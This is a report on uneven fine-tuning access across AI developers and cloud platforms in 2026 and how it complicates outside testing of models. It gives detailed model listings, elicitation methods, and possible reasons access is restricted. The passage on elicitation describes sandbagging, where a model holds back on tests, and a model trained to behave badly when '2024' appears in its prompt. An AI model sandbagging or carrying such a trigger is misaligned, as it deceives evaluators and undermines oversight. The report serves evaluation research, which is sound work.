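# Uneven fine-tuning access across AI developers and its effect on outside testing

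## What fine-tuning is and why outside testers want it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on new examples or rewards. Companies use it to fit a general model to a narrow job, such as sorting insurance claims or writing in a house style. People who test models for dangerous abilities also use it, because a little training sometimes gets a model to do things that no instruction could. As of October 2026, some developers let outsiders fine-tune their models, though usually not their newest and strongest ones, and others don't allow it at all. Outside testers therefore have trouble treating every developer's model alike when a test involves training.

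### How training changes a model

A language model uses numbers called weights to calculate, from a given text, the probabilities of what text comes next. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article by the American AI company Thinking Machines. In prompting, the user puts instructions and perhaps a few worked examples before the question, which leaves the weights unchanged and affects only that conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones, and its effect persists across conversations.

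Suppose a tester wants to give a model a school chemistry exam, and the marking program accepts only a number to three significant figures and a unit, on a line of their own. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the tester writes a few hundred practice questions with correctly formatted answers. For each answer, the training program computes the probability the model gave each successive piece of text, adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and adjusts the model's weights to make the sum smaller. After enough examples, the model writes "0.250 mol" instead of a paragraph containing the number. Google Cloud, which sells tuning of Google's Gemini models, gives hundreds to thousands of examples as the typical dataset size and lists strict output formats among the best uses of the method.

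Preference tuning is useful for qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. The chemistry teacher might compare two correct explanations of why salt dissolves in water and mark the clearer one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable and answers like the others less probable. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* advises customers to run a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before training on the pairs.

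Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own answers instead of supplied examples. A grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Balancing chemical equations suits RFT well because a short program can count the atoms on each side. Suppose the model attempts one equation eight times and two attempts balance. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. In the scheme that Thinking Machines used, the trainer subtracts this average from each score, so the two good attempts count as +0.75 and the six bad ones as −0.25, and the model's weights are adjusted accordingly. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, includes the same limit as a practical condition: a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. A model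 also gains nothing from training on a task it always gets right.

The grader can be more than a simple program. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questionnaires about a fictional company's security policy. Half of its score comes from an exact match on the verdict and half from a second model's rating of the explanation. OpenAI offers the method only for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning, often hidden from the customer, before they answer. The datasets can be small, and Google Cloud puts the size at dozens to a few hundred prompts.

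### Adapters, hosting and who holds the weights

Updating every weight is full fine-tuning. For models with tens of billions of weights the cost makes it impractical in many cases, as MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains, so most people train an adapter instead: a small set of added weights, while the original ones stay fixed. The leading kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers (matrices), and LoRA replaces each chosen matrix W with

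W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), W has d rows and d̃ columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d̃ columns. Training changes only B and A. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d or d̃, and the setting α controls how strongly the adapter acts. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or one for every 256 in W.

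A tester with a few thousand examples probably loses little by using adapters instead of full fine-tuning, at least on models like those Thinking Machines studied. The company compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately in each condition. Adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter to absorb. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information a score carries: about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield some 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights.

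Adapters also suit companies that rent out their models, because one server can keep a single copy of the original weights alongside many customers' adapters. This makes hosted fine-tuning practical, where the training runs on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. The customer uploads a file of examples, picks a model and a method, starts the job and gets back an address for sending questions to the fine-tuned model. The customer never holds the weights, and the host decides which models, methods and settings to offer. The host may also decide which data to accept. For example, OpenAI automatically screens training files for reinforcement fine-tuning before the job can proceed.

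Testers depend more on such a service when the developer doesn't publish the model's weights. Outsiders can reach a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, only through a service, so they can fine-tune it only in the ways the service allows, if it allows fine-tuning at all. Anyone can download and train an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, and a tester with enough hardware can choose everything about the training.

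### What testers do with it

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to make a model show the most it can do. It includes careful prompts, tools such as a command line, repeated attempts and software that guides the model through a long task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists fine-tuning among the methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of how it tests. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques in general helped as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

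The most common reason to fine-tune is to bring out an ability that prompting misses. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for the ability to act on their own, asks testers to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. In its guidelines, METR distinguishes "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, from "spurious" ones that a little training or a bug fix would remove. Spurious failures include submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget unused and being unable to keep to a simple format. A model that fails this way may still have the ability being tested, just as a chemistry candidate who loses every mark over significant figures may have done the chemistry perfectly.

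METR argues for measuring models after such repairs because someone may later fine-tune a model that its developer has published or a thief has copied, and because users of a widely deployed model will try far more approaches than any tester can. METR also raises the possibility that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test without removing the underlying ability. It offered all of this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and in 2024 it had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method.

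A model might also hold back of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out three conditions for fine-tuning to stop this. The model has to hold back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training signal has to penalise it for doing so, and the penalty has to be strong enough to stop it. Any of these conditions can fail. If the tester trains the model on human demonstrations and the model's own best strategy is better than the human one, imitation could even lower its score.

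The opposite worry is that fine-tuning teaches the skill it was meant to uncover. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that behaves badly whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from direct training, so success would be little evidence of what the model could do beforehand. UK AISI guards against inflated scores by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing. But the less the elicitation tasks resemble the test tasks, the more room a model has to hold back only on the test.

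Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a test question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered. METR counts such refusals as spurious failures. A tester who wants to measure what a model can do, rather than how well its safeguards work, needs to keep refusals from affecting the results. Fine-tuning access can make this possible, as can a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, if the developer agrees to share one.

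Other studies examine the effects of training itself, including how it changes a model's propensities. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do, though the line is blurry and the Redwood Research essay acknowledges having no precise way to draw it. For example, a model may be able to tell a user that his titration result is wrong and still tend to agree with him. To study how training changes such tendencies, a tester measures them, fine-tunes the model, and measures them again, often with questions unrelated to the training data. If a few hundred examples of polite chemistry tutoring made the model more inclined to flatter people about their business plans, that would be worth knowing before customers start fine-tuning it.

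Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside testers' access by depth. At the shallowest level, testers can only send questions and read answers. At the next level, they can fine-tune the model on their own data. The researchers argue that this brings out harmful behaviours that otherwise stay latent, and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. They consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can modify themselves, either through public weights or a hosted service, since the version the developer tested is only a starting point. Better prompts can partly make up for a lack of fine-tuning access when testers are measuring a model's abilities, but not when they are studying what training does to it.

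### Why a common scale is hard to come by

Governments, customers and researchers often want to compare different developers' models. This requires a common scale, with the same tasks, procedures and scoring applied to every model. Using the same tasks is fairly easy, and scoring can be the same if the same human experts or grading program mark every model's answers. It is harder to put equal effort into drawing out what each model can do. UK AISI considers it a key question how much bespoke elicitation to do for each model when time is short, and how that choice affects comparisons between systems. It also found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so it wrote a standard protocol for its own teams.

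Developers publish their own risk reports, but the results are not measured on a common scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) collected what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation, for one model each, as of November 2025. It found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described a different mix of methods. In hacking tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at some challenges, while Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between ten and fifty. That difference alone can make a comparison misleading. If a model has a one-in-twenty chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the challenge counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model has a 46% chance of passing with twelve attempts and a 92% chance with fifty. OpenAI also mentioned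 custom post-training, such as helpful-only versions, without specifying which tests used it.

Written commitments also leave developers room to fine-tune to different degrees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that explicitly counts fine-tuning as part of elicitation. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point but noted that it could have specified how much computing power goes into the fine-tuning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute's summary lists fine-tuning as an example. But the code ties the effort to each model's likely misusers and expected use, so two developers could both comply and still produce scores that can't be compared. The European Commission notes that the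 code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

Developers' reports do not put every model through the same procedure, but an outside tester could in principle. Suppose the tester gives each model the best available prompt, fine-tunes it on five hundred examples, and then tests it. This works for open-weight models and, within the host's limits, for closed models with hosted fine-tuning. A closed model without fine-tuning can only be prompted. If the tester leaves that model out, the comparison lacks a model that may be among the strongest. If the tester reports its prompted score next to the others' fine-tuned scores, nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the training. Skipping fine-tuning for every model would treat them equally, but the scores would then understate what people could get out of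 the models they are free to train.

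## Which developers' models can be fine-tuned, and on which platforms

In late November 2026, a tester with a new account could fine-tune a Gemini model that Google had released in September. OpenAI's own platform had stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May. The newest Anthropic model that a major cloud company listed for fine-tuning was a Claude model from March 2024.

Access depends on the platform as well as the developer, because cloud companies also sell other firms' models. Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock each carry models from several developers but let customers fine-tune only some of them. Google Cloud sells access to Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse, but every tuning announcement in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* from 19 May to 23 November 2026 concerned Google's own Gemini. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*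 and Amazon's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* list the models that customers can fine-tune on the other two platforms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the closing dates for the company's own fine-tuning service.

Cloud companies usually release a feature in stages. In a preview, customers can try the feature before the company fully commits to supporting it. A private preview is open only to customers the company has approved. General availability is the full release. Microsoft (2026) labels GPT-5 fine-tuning "gated" general availability, meaning that it is fully supported but customers still need approval to use it.

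| Model family | Kinds of fine-tuning | Platform | Who could use it | Newest tunable model listed | Newer or larger model, for comparison | Date of listing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 series | SFT; on Foundry also preference tuning | OpenAI; Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI: active existing customers, until 6 January 2027. Foundry: customers generally | GPT-4.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, 18 November; Microsoft, 21 May |
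| OpenAI o-series | RFT | OpenAI; Microsoft Foundry | As for the GPT-4 series | o4-mini, due to shut down at OpenAI on 23 October | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, 3 August; Microsoft, 21 May |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | RFT | Microsoft Foundry | Customers with Microsoft's approval | GPT-5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Microsoft, 30 May |
| Google Gemini | SFT; RFT in preview | Google Cloud | Customers generally | Gemini 3.8 Flash (SFT); Gemini 3.5 Flash (RFT) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud, 23 November |
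| Anthropic Claude | Kind not given | Amazon Bedrock | Customers using one American region | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2 | AWS, 2 June |
| Amazon Nova | Kind not given | Amazon Bedrock | Customers using one American region | Nova 2 Lite | Nova Pro (older but larger, also tunable) | AWS, 2 June |
| xAI Grok | None listed | Google Cloud and Foundry, for queries only | No one | None | Grok 4.7 | Google Cloud, 23 November; Microsoft, 21 May |
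| Meta Muse | None listed | Google Cloud, for queries only | No one | None | Muse Wonder | Google Cloud, 23 November |
| Meta Llama (open-weight) | SFT on Foundry, in preview; any kind on the tester's own hardware | Foundry; Bedrock; own hardware | Anyone | Llama 3.3 70B | Muse Wonder | Microsoft, 21 May; AWS, 2 June |
| Alibaba Qwen (open-weight) | SFT on Foundry, in preview; any kind on the tester's own hardware | Foundry; own hardware | Anyone | Qwen-32B | Qwen3-235B | Microsoft, 21 May |
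| OpenAI gpt-oss (open-weight) | SFT on Foundry, in preview; any kind on the tester's own hardware | Foundry; own hardware | Anyone | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-6.1 Sol | Microsoft, 21 May |
| Mistral's Ministral | SFT, in preview | Foundry | Customers generally | Ministral-3B | No larger Mistral model listed | Microsoft, 21 May |

The Microsoft and AWS entries are about six months older than Google's. They show what those platforms offered in the spring, so a tester needs to check them again before planning a study that relies on them.

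### OpenAI's own platform

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which customers can start without negotiating a contract. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

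The July rule probably restricts testers more than businesses. A company that sorts its support tickets with a fine-tuned model queries it every day, so it stays eligible. A research group tends to train a model for one study and stop using it after publishing the results. If the group finished its last measurements in April, OpenAI would have counted it as inactive in July, however much fine-tuning it had done before. A group that formed after 7 May could not qualify.

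Eligible customers had few models to choose from. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 4 June, and OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. A customer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* described the same options and complained that they left little room to experiment.

OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, along with all their fine-tuned versions, to shut down on 23 October. By 18 November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but only indirect evidence of one. OpenAI's platform supported reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, so if that model shut down on schedule, reinforcement fine-tuning there ended 75 days before the final closing date.

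That leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning. On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down both on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Fine-tuned versions will shut down at the same time as the models they came from, so a customer who starts a job just before the deadline will have little more than a week to test the result. OpenAI gave three months' notice, half the minimum it states for generally available models.

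The exact deadline is slightly unclear. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quoted OpenAI's email as saying "through January 6, 2027", but under OpenAI's published timeline, customers lose access on that date. The last day testers can safely count on is therefore 5 January.

OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires, but customers may not be able to fine-tune the replacement. For example, it recommended replacing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but its June guides to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning included no GPT-5 models. Customers who follow this recommendation get a newer model but have to go back to prompting.

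The shutdown also makes published studies harder to check. Suppose a group reports in December that fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on a chemistry test by 20 points. After 14 January, nobody will be able to query that fine-tuned model on OpenAI's platform or train another one there, so anyone who wants to repeat the study will need to find GPT-4.1 somewhere else.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry

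New testers could still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for building AI applications, after OpenAI turned new customers away. On 21 May, two weeks after that change, Microsoft still listed all three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. All four were generally available. Customers needed a paid account and the right permissions, but no history of fine-tuning.

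In April, Microsoft made cheaper o4-mini training available from more than 13 of its cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI announced that it was retiring o4-mini from its own service.

Microsoft has sometimes kept OpenAI's older models running on Foundry for longer than OpenAI has, so OpenAI's shutdown dates may not apply there. In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training both models. Microsoft had already promised in 2025 to keep customers' fine-tuned models running after the original models retired. A tester who wants to use GPT-4.1 after January can ask Microsoft when it will retire the model on Foundry. The GPT-4o extension covered only current customers, so new customers may not get a similar one.

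Foundry is also the only public service on these lists that offers GPT-5 fine-tuning. Microsoft listed it as a private preview on 21 May and announced gated general availability on 30 May, with customers requesting access through Foundry's model catalogue. The version on offer dates from 7 August 2025, so approved customers waited almost ten months for full support. On 11 June, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5 from its own service on 11 December.

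Microsoft's announcement did not include the criteria for approval. This makes GPT-5 an awkward choice for a test that other groups should be able to repeat, because one group may get access while another with the same plan does not.

Access also depends on the type of training. Microsoft listed GPT-5 and o4-mini only for reinforcement fine-tuning. It listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, and most of them for preference tuning as well. No closed OpenAI model on the list supported both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. A tester with five hundred worked chemistry answers could train GPT-4.1 to imitate them, but would have to write a grader instead to fine-tune GPT-5.

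In a private preview of what it calls agentic reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft let selected customers train reasoning models to use the customers' own tools, with rewards based on the outcome. This would be useful to testers who study models that run code or search databases, but they need an invitation from Microsoft.

### Google's Gemini models

Google has moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI, opening more models to fine-tuning during 2026. Google Cloud dates every change in its release notes, so readers can work out how long customers waited to fine-tune each model after its release.

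| Gemini model | General release (2026) | Fine-tuning | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May | RFT preview, 15 June | 27 |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May | SFT preview, 22 June | 34 |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May | SFT general availability, 19 October | 153 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | SFT general availability, 19 October | 90 |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July | None by 23 November | 125 and counting |
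| 3.7 Flash | 13 August | None by 23 November | 102 and counting |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September | SFT general availability, 20 November | 79 |
| 4 Argon | 13 October | None by 23 November | 41 and counting |
| 4 Carbon | 10 November | None by 23 November | 13 and counting |
| 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | None by 23 November | 11 and counting |
| 4 Neon | 18 November | None by 23 November | 5 and counting |

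With 3.5 Flash, testers willing to use a preview could start after about a month, but those who needed the full release, perhaps because their employer forbids preview services, had to wait five months. The wait for full release has since fallen to 90 days for 3.5 Flash-Lite and 79 days for 3.8 Flash, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

Even 79 days is long compared with the pace of Google's releases. The four Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 came out 63, 23 and 20 days apart. When supervised fine-tuning for 3.5 Flash reached general availability on 19 October, Google had already released three newer Flash models and Gemini 4 Argon. Fine-tuning for 3.8 Flash arrived eight days after Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday work. Google provides instructions for switching from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen.

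Testers also can't assume that every model will eventually be tunable. Google announced fine-tuning for 3.8 Flash but never for 3.6 or 3.7 Flash. A tester who planned a study in August around fine-tuning 3.7 Flash that autumn would still have been waiting on 23 November.

The lack of any announcement for Gemini 4 is harder to interpret. Argon had been out for 41 days by then, longer than 3.5 Flash took to reach either preview but much shorter than any of the waits for general availability. The record so far fits either a delay of a few more weeks or a decision to keep Gemini 4 closed. One reason to doubt that tuning is coming is that all the tuning announcements since May were for Flash and Flash-Lite models, the faster and cheaper part of Google's range. Google describes Argon and Carbon as frontier models, and it announced no tuning in that period for its previous high-end model, Gemini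 3.1 Pro, either.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is less widely available than supervised fine-tuning. On 16 August, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash. In September, Google added a way to set up these jobs from its website, still in preview, but by 23 November it had not announced a second model or a full release. A tester who wants to compare supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on the same recent Gemini model therefore has to use 3.5 Flash.

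Google Cloud also limits some models to approved customers, but approval gives them access to finished models, not to training. On 16 September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version Google had trained further for security work, to approved customers. Customers approved for defensive security work can also get special versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon. These versions might answer security questions that the ordinary ones refuse, which would remove one reason for testers to fine-tune, but they would not help testers study what training does to a model.

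### Claude and Nova on Amazon Bedrock

On 2 June, AWS listed only one Claude model for fine-tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, whose full name includes the date 7 March 2024. Customers could train it only in the us-west-2 region. Microsoft's May list included no Claude models. Google Cloud announced no Claude fine-tuning between May and November, although it added at least eight new Claude models to its catalogue in that time, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more powerful Claude Fable 5.2.

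So AWS was still offering Claude 3 Haiku in June, more than two years after its release. It is less certain that a fine-tuning job would run in November. AWS published this copy of the list in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, with a warning that services vary by region, but the list places the model in an American region. A tester would need an ordinary AWS account with access to us-west-2, and should run a trial job before promising anyone results for Claude.

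Even if the job runs, the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's current models. The newest closed models on the lists for supervised fine-tuning are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), so the oldest and newest are almost 30 months apart. If a tester compared the three and the Gemini model did best, the result would mostly show that models improved between 2024 and 2026.

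Anthropic, like Google, has a separate route for customers who mainly want fewer refusals. Its Cyber Verification Program, in preview on Google Cloud since 14 September, lifts some default restrictions for verified organisations that do defensive security work. The program covers Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, all far newer than Claude 3 Haiku. Verified customers can question these models more freely, but Google Cloud announced no way to train them.

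Amazon allows fine-tuning on more of its own models. The AWS list includes the first-generation Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, the second-generation Nova 2 Lite, and an image generator, Nova Canvas, which matters less for the tests discussed here. Customers could fine-tune these models only in the us-east-1 region. Nova 2 Lite was the only second-generation model on the list, so testers who wanted a larger model had to use the first-generation Nova Pro. AWS's table does not show which kind of fine-tuning each model supports, so testers need to look that up separately.

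### Grok, Muse and Mistral's models

A cloud platform may let customers query a model without letting them fine-tune it. Google Cloud made Grok 4.6 generally available in September and Grok 4.7 in October, with no mention of fine-tuning. Microsoft added Grok 4.3 to Foundry in May, but its list of trainable models that month included no Grok models. AWS did not list any Grok models as trainable either.

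Testers can easily fine-tune Meta's older Llama models, but not its newer Muse models. The Llama models are open-weight, and Microsoft and AWS each listed some of them for fine-tuning. Google Cloud began offering Muse Spark 1.3 in preview on 24 September, and by 9 November it also had Muse Wonder and Muse Ember in preview. Customers can send the Muse models text and images, but Google announced no way to train them.

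Microsoft's list included one model from the French developer Mistral, the November 2024 version of Ministral-3B, which was available for supervised fine-tuning in public preview. The model is very small, with about 3 billion weights, so testing it would reveal little about what Mistral's larger models can do.

The cloud companies' lists don't show that xAI, Meta or Mistral refuses fine-tuning in general, because a developer can also sell it on its own platform or agree to it by contract. Before writing that one of these three developers' models can't be fine-tuned, a tester should check the developer's documentation and ask the developer directly.

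### Open-weight families and the services that train them

Testers with enough hardware can train an open-weight model on the day it comes out, without an approval list. Hosted services help testers who lack the hardware, but they support only a small share of the available models.

On 21 May, Microsoft listed Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-20b for supervised fine-tuning, all in public preview. On 2 June, AWS offered a wider choice of Llama models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, four of Llama 3.2, and Llama 3.3 70B. The sizes ran from 1 billion to 90 billion weights, which would suit a tester checking whether larger models gain more from the same training. Llama 3.3 70B was the only open-weight model that both companies listed.

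Both lists lag behind the open-weight models that people can download. In May, Microsoft added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi 2.6, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, to the models customers can query on Foundry, but its list of trainable models that month included neither. Google Cloud began serving the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the second half of the year but announced no way to train them there. A tester who wants to fine-tune a strong open-weight model may therefore need to rent computers and run the training independently, which for models of this size takes more money and engineering skill than uploading a file.

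Open weights also protect a study against later shutdowns. In July, Google Cloud announced that it would retire its hosted versions of sixteen open models on 21 October, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. A tester who had downloaded the weights and kept the trained adapter could continue on any other machine, and could give the adapter to another group to check. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's platform cannot do this because they never had the weights.

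Testers will therefore still be able to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, after January 2027. It cannot substitute for GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends to customers leaving GPT-5 and o3.

### How to verify a listing

Lists of models that can be fine-tuned go out of date quickly, and lists from the same company can conflict. In May, OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for programmers, listed four models: babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. A few weeks later, its guide to supervised fine-tuning listed three GPT-4.1 models and none of those four. The reference also allowed programmers to enter other model names, so its four were presumably examples that nobody had updated. A tester who read only the reference would have missed OpenAI's newest tunable models.

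A more reliable check starts with the platform's list of supported models, then moves to its release notes and retirement schedule. The list shows what the company intends to offer, the release notes show what has changed since, and the schedule shows how long a trained model will last. Someone who read only Microsoft's list of 21 May would have recorded GPT-5 on Foundry as a private preview, which was out of date by 30 May. OpenAI's retirement schedule gave no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 on 3 August, but by 18 November the model had less than two months left. OpenAI also lets programs request a model's shutdown date, so a tester can automate a daily check.

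The next step is to run a small trial job. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept as few as ten examples for supervised fine-tuning. Ten school chemistry questions with correctly formatted answers would show whether the platform accepts the model, finishes the training and lets the tester query the result. Microsoft warns that so few examples won't noticeably change a model's answers, but they don't need to for this trial.

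Testers can easily overlook whether they will be able to query a model after fine-tuning it. On Foundry, an ordinary user may train a model, but only someone with an owner's role may deploy it, which makes it available for queries. A tester without that role could complete a training job, assume they had all the access they needed, and then find that they can't test the model.

A failed job does not prove that a model is closed to fine-tuning. The tester may have picked the wrong region, an easy mistake with Claude 3 Haiku. Foundry shows the open-weight models only in the newer version of its website and only to accounts of a certain type. In August, Google Cloud accepted reinforcement fine-tuning jobs only through the beta version of its API, so a job sent through the standard version would have failed even though the model was available. Before reporting that a model can't be fine-tuned,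 a tester should rule out these causes and ask the company's support staff.

Finally, the tester should record the date, the type of account, the region, the model's full name, the kind of fine-tuning, the release stage and the outcome, with the exact text of any error. An entry might read "24 November 2026, new account, United States, gemini-3.8-flash, SFT, general availability, job completed and model answered." The type of account matters because OpenAI treats new and existing customers differently, and Microsoft distinguishes approved customers from the rest, so two testers could get opposite results on the same day.

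The record should also distinguish between models the tester has trained, models a company lists but the tester hasn't tried, and models for which the tester found no public listing. A dated statement such as "We found no public fine-tuning for Gemini 4 Argon on 23 November 2026" will still be true a year later, unlike "Gemini 4 Argon can't be fine-tuned", which could be wrong within a week. In a study that runs for several months, the tester should repeat the check before each round of training, since access may have changed.

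## Why the newest models and reasoning models are often excluded

The platforms' lists show which models customers can fine-tune, but not why others are missing. OpenAI gave its customers a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. Google describes a technical drawback of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning models, though it still sells the service. Safety and trade-secret protection are also plausible reasons, but the evidence for them is mostly circumstantial.

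### Falling demand

OpenAI's public timeline lists the dates of the wind-down but not the reason. In a May 2026 email to customers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 "are much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

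This is plausible for the work most businesses do. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for jobs such as sorting text into fixed categories, keeping answers short and replacing the names in a chat summary with numbered labels. A model that follows instructions reliably could do all of these from a prompt. In the chemistry exam example, a customer who once needed a few hundred examples to get "0.250 mol" on a line of its own may now need only a one-sentence prompt. Demand did look stronger two years earlier, when OpenAI, in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), called fine-tuning one of the features developers requested most.

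Demand for fine-tuning may have split rather than disappeared. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, who argues that a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while most others have turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If Voss is right, hosted fine-tuning services are losing customers from both groups. Microsoft (2026) was still promoting o4-mini fine-tuning in April 2026, calling the model one of the most popular for reasoning-heavy work. But Microsoft was describing the model's popularity rather than demand for fine-tuning it, and it had a service to sell.

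Falling demand would also explain why the newest models are the least likely to be tunable, because they follow instructions best and so their customers have the least need to fine-tune them. Testers' need for fine-tuning changes little, since better instruction following removes some spurious failures but doesn't reveal abilities that prompting misses or show how training changes a model's propensities.

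### The cost of serving tuned models

Low demand matters more if each customer is expensive to serve. Storage is probably a minor cost. If an adapter for a model with a trillion weights has one number for every thousand weights, it takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a thousand customers' adapters together need about as much space as one copy of the model.

Answering queries is more likely to be the expensive part of offering fine-tuning. A server works efficiently when it processes many customers' requests together, using the same weights for all of them. A request to a fine-tuned model also needs that customer's adapter, which the server has to load and run as an extra calculation. If the customer sends ten requests a day, the host has to either keep the adapter loaded while it is mostly unused or make the customer wait for it to load.

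The clearest public clue to these costs is Google Cloud's pricing. Google charges 1.5 times the ordinary rate for queries to fine-tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards, while its older guide to tuning Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 includes no such surcharge. The surcharge may not reflect Google's costs, though, since Google may be charging what customers will pay. The older guide's caps on adapter size only partly fit a concern about the cost of large models. The cap is 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 on the cheaper 2.5 Flash, but it is also 8 on 2.0 Flash, another cheap model.

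There is even less evidence about OpenAI's reasons. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the company had given up on fine-tuning until it had computing power to spare. OpenAI's retirement policy slightly supports this guess. Under the policy, some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity through the sales team, which suggests that money is sometimes the obstacle to running old models. Cost is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI's quoted explanation concerns what customers pay for prompting, not what OpenAI pays to host adapters.

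### What supervised training does to a reasoning model

Reasoning models have a separate problem. They write out their working before they answer, but supervised examples normally contain only the question and the answer, because few organisations record how their staff reached each conclusion.

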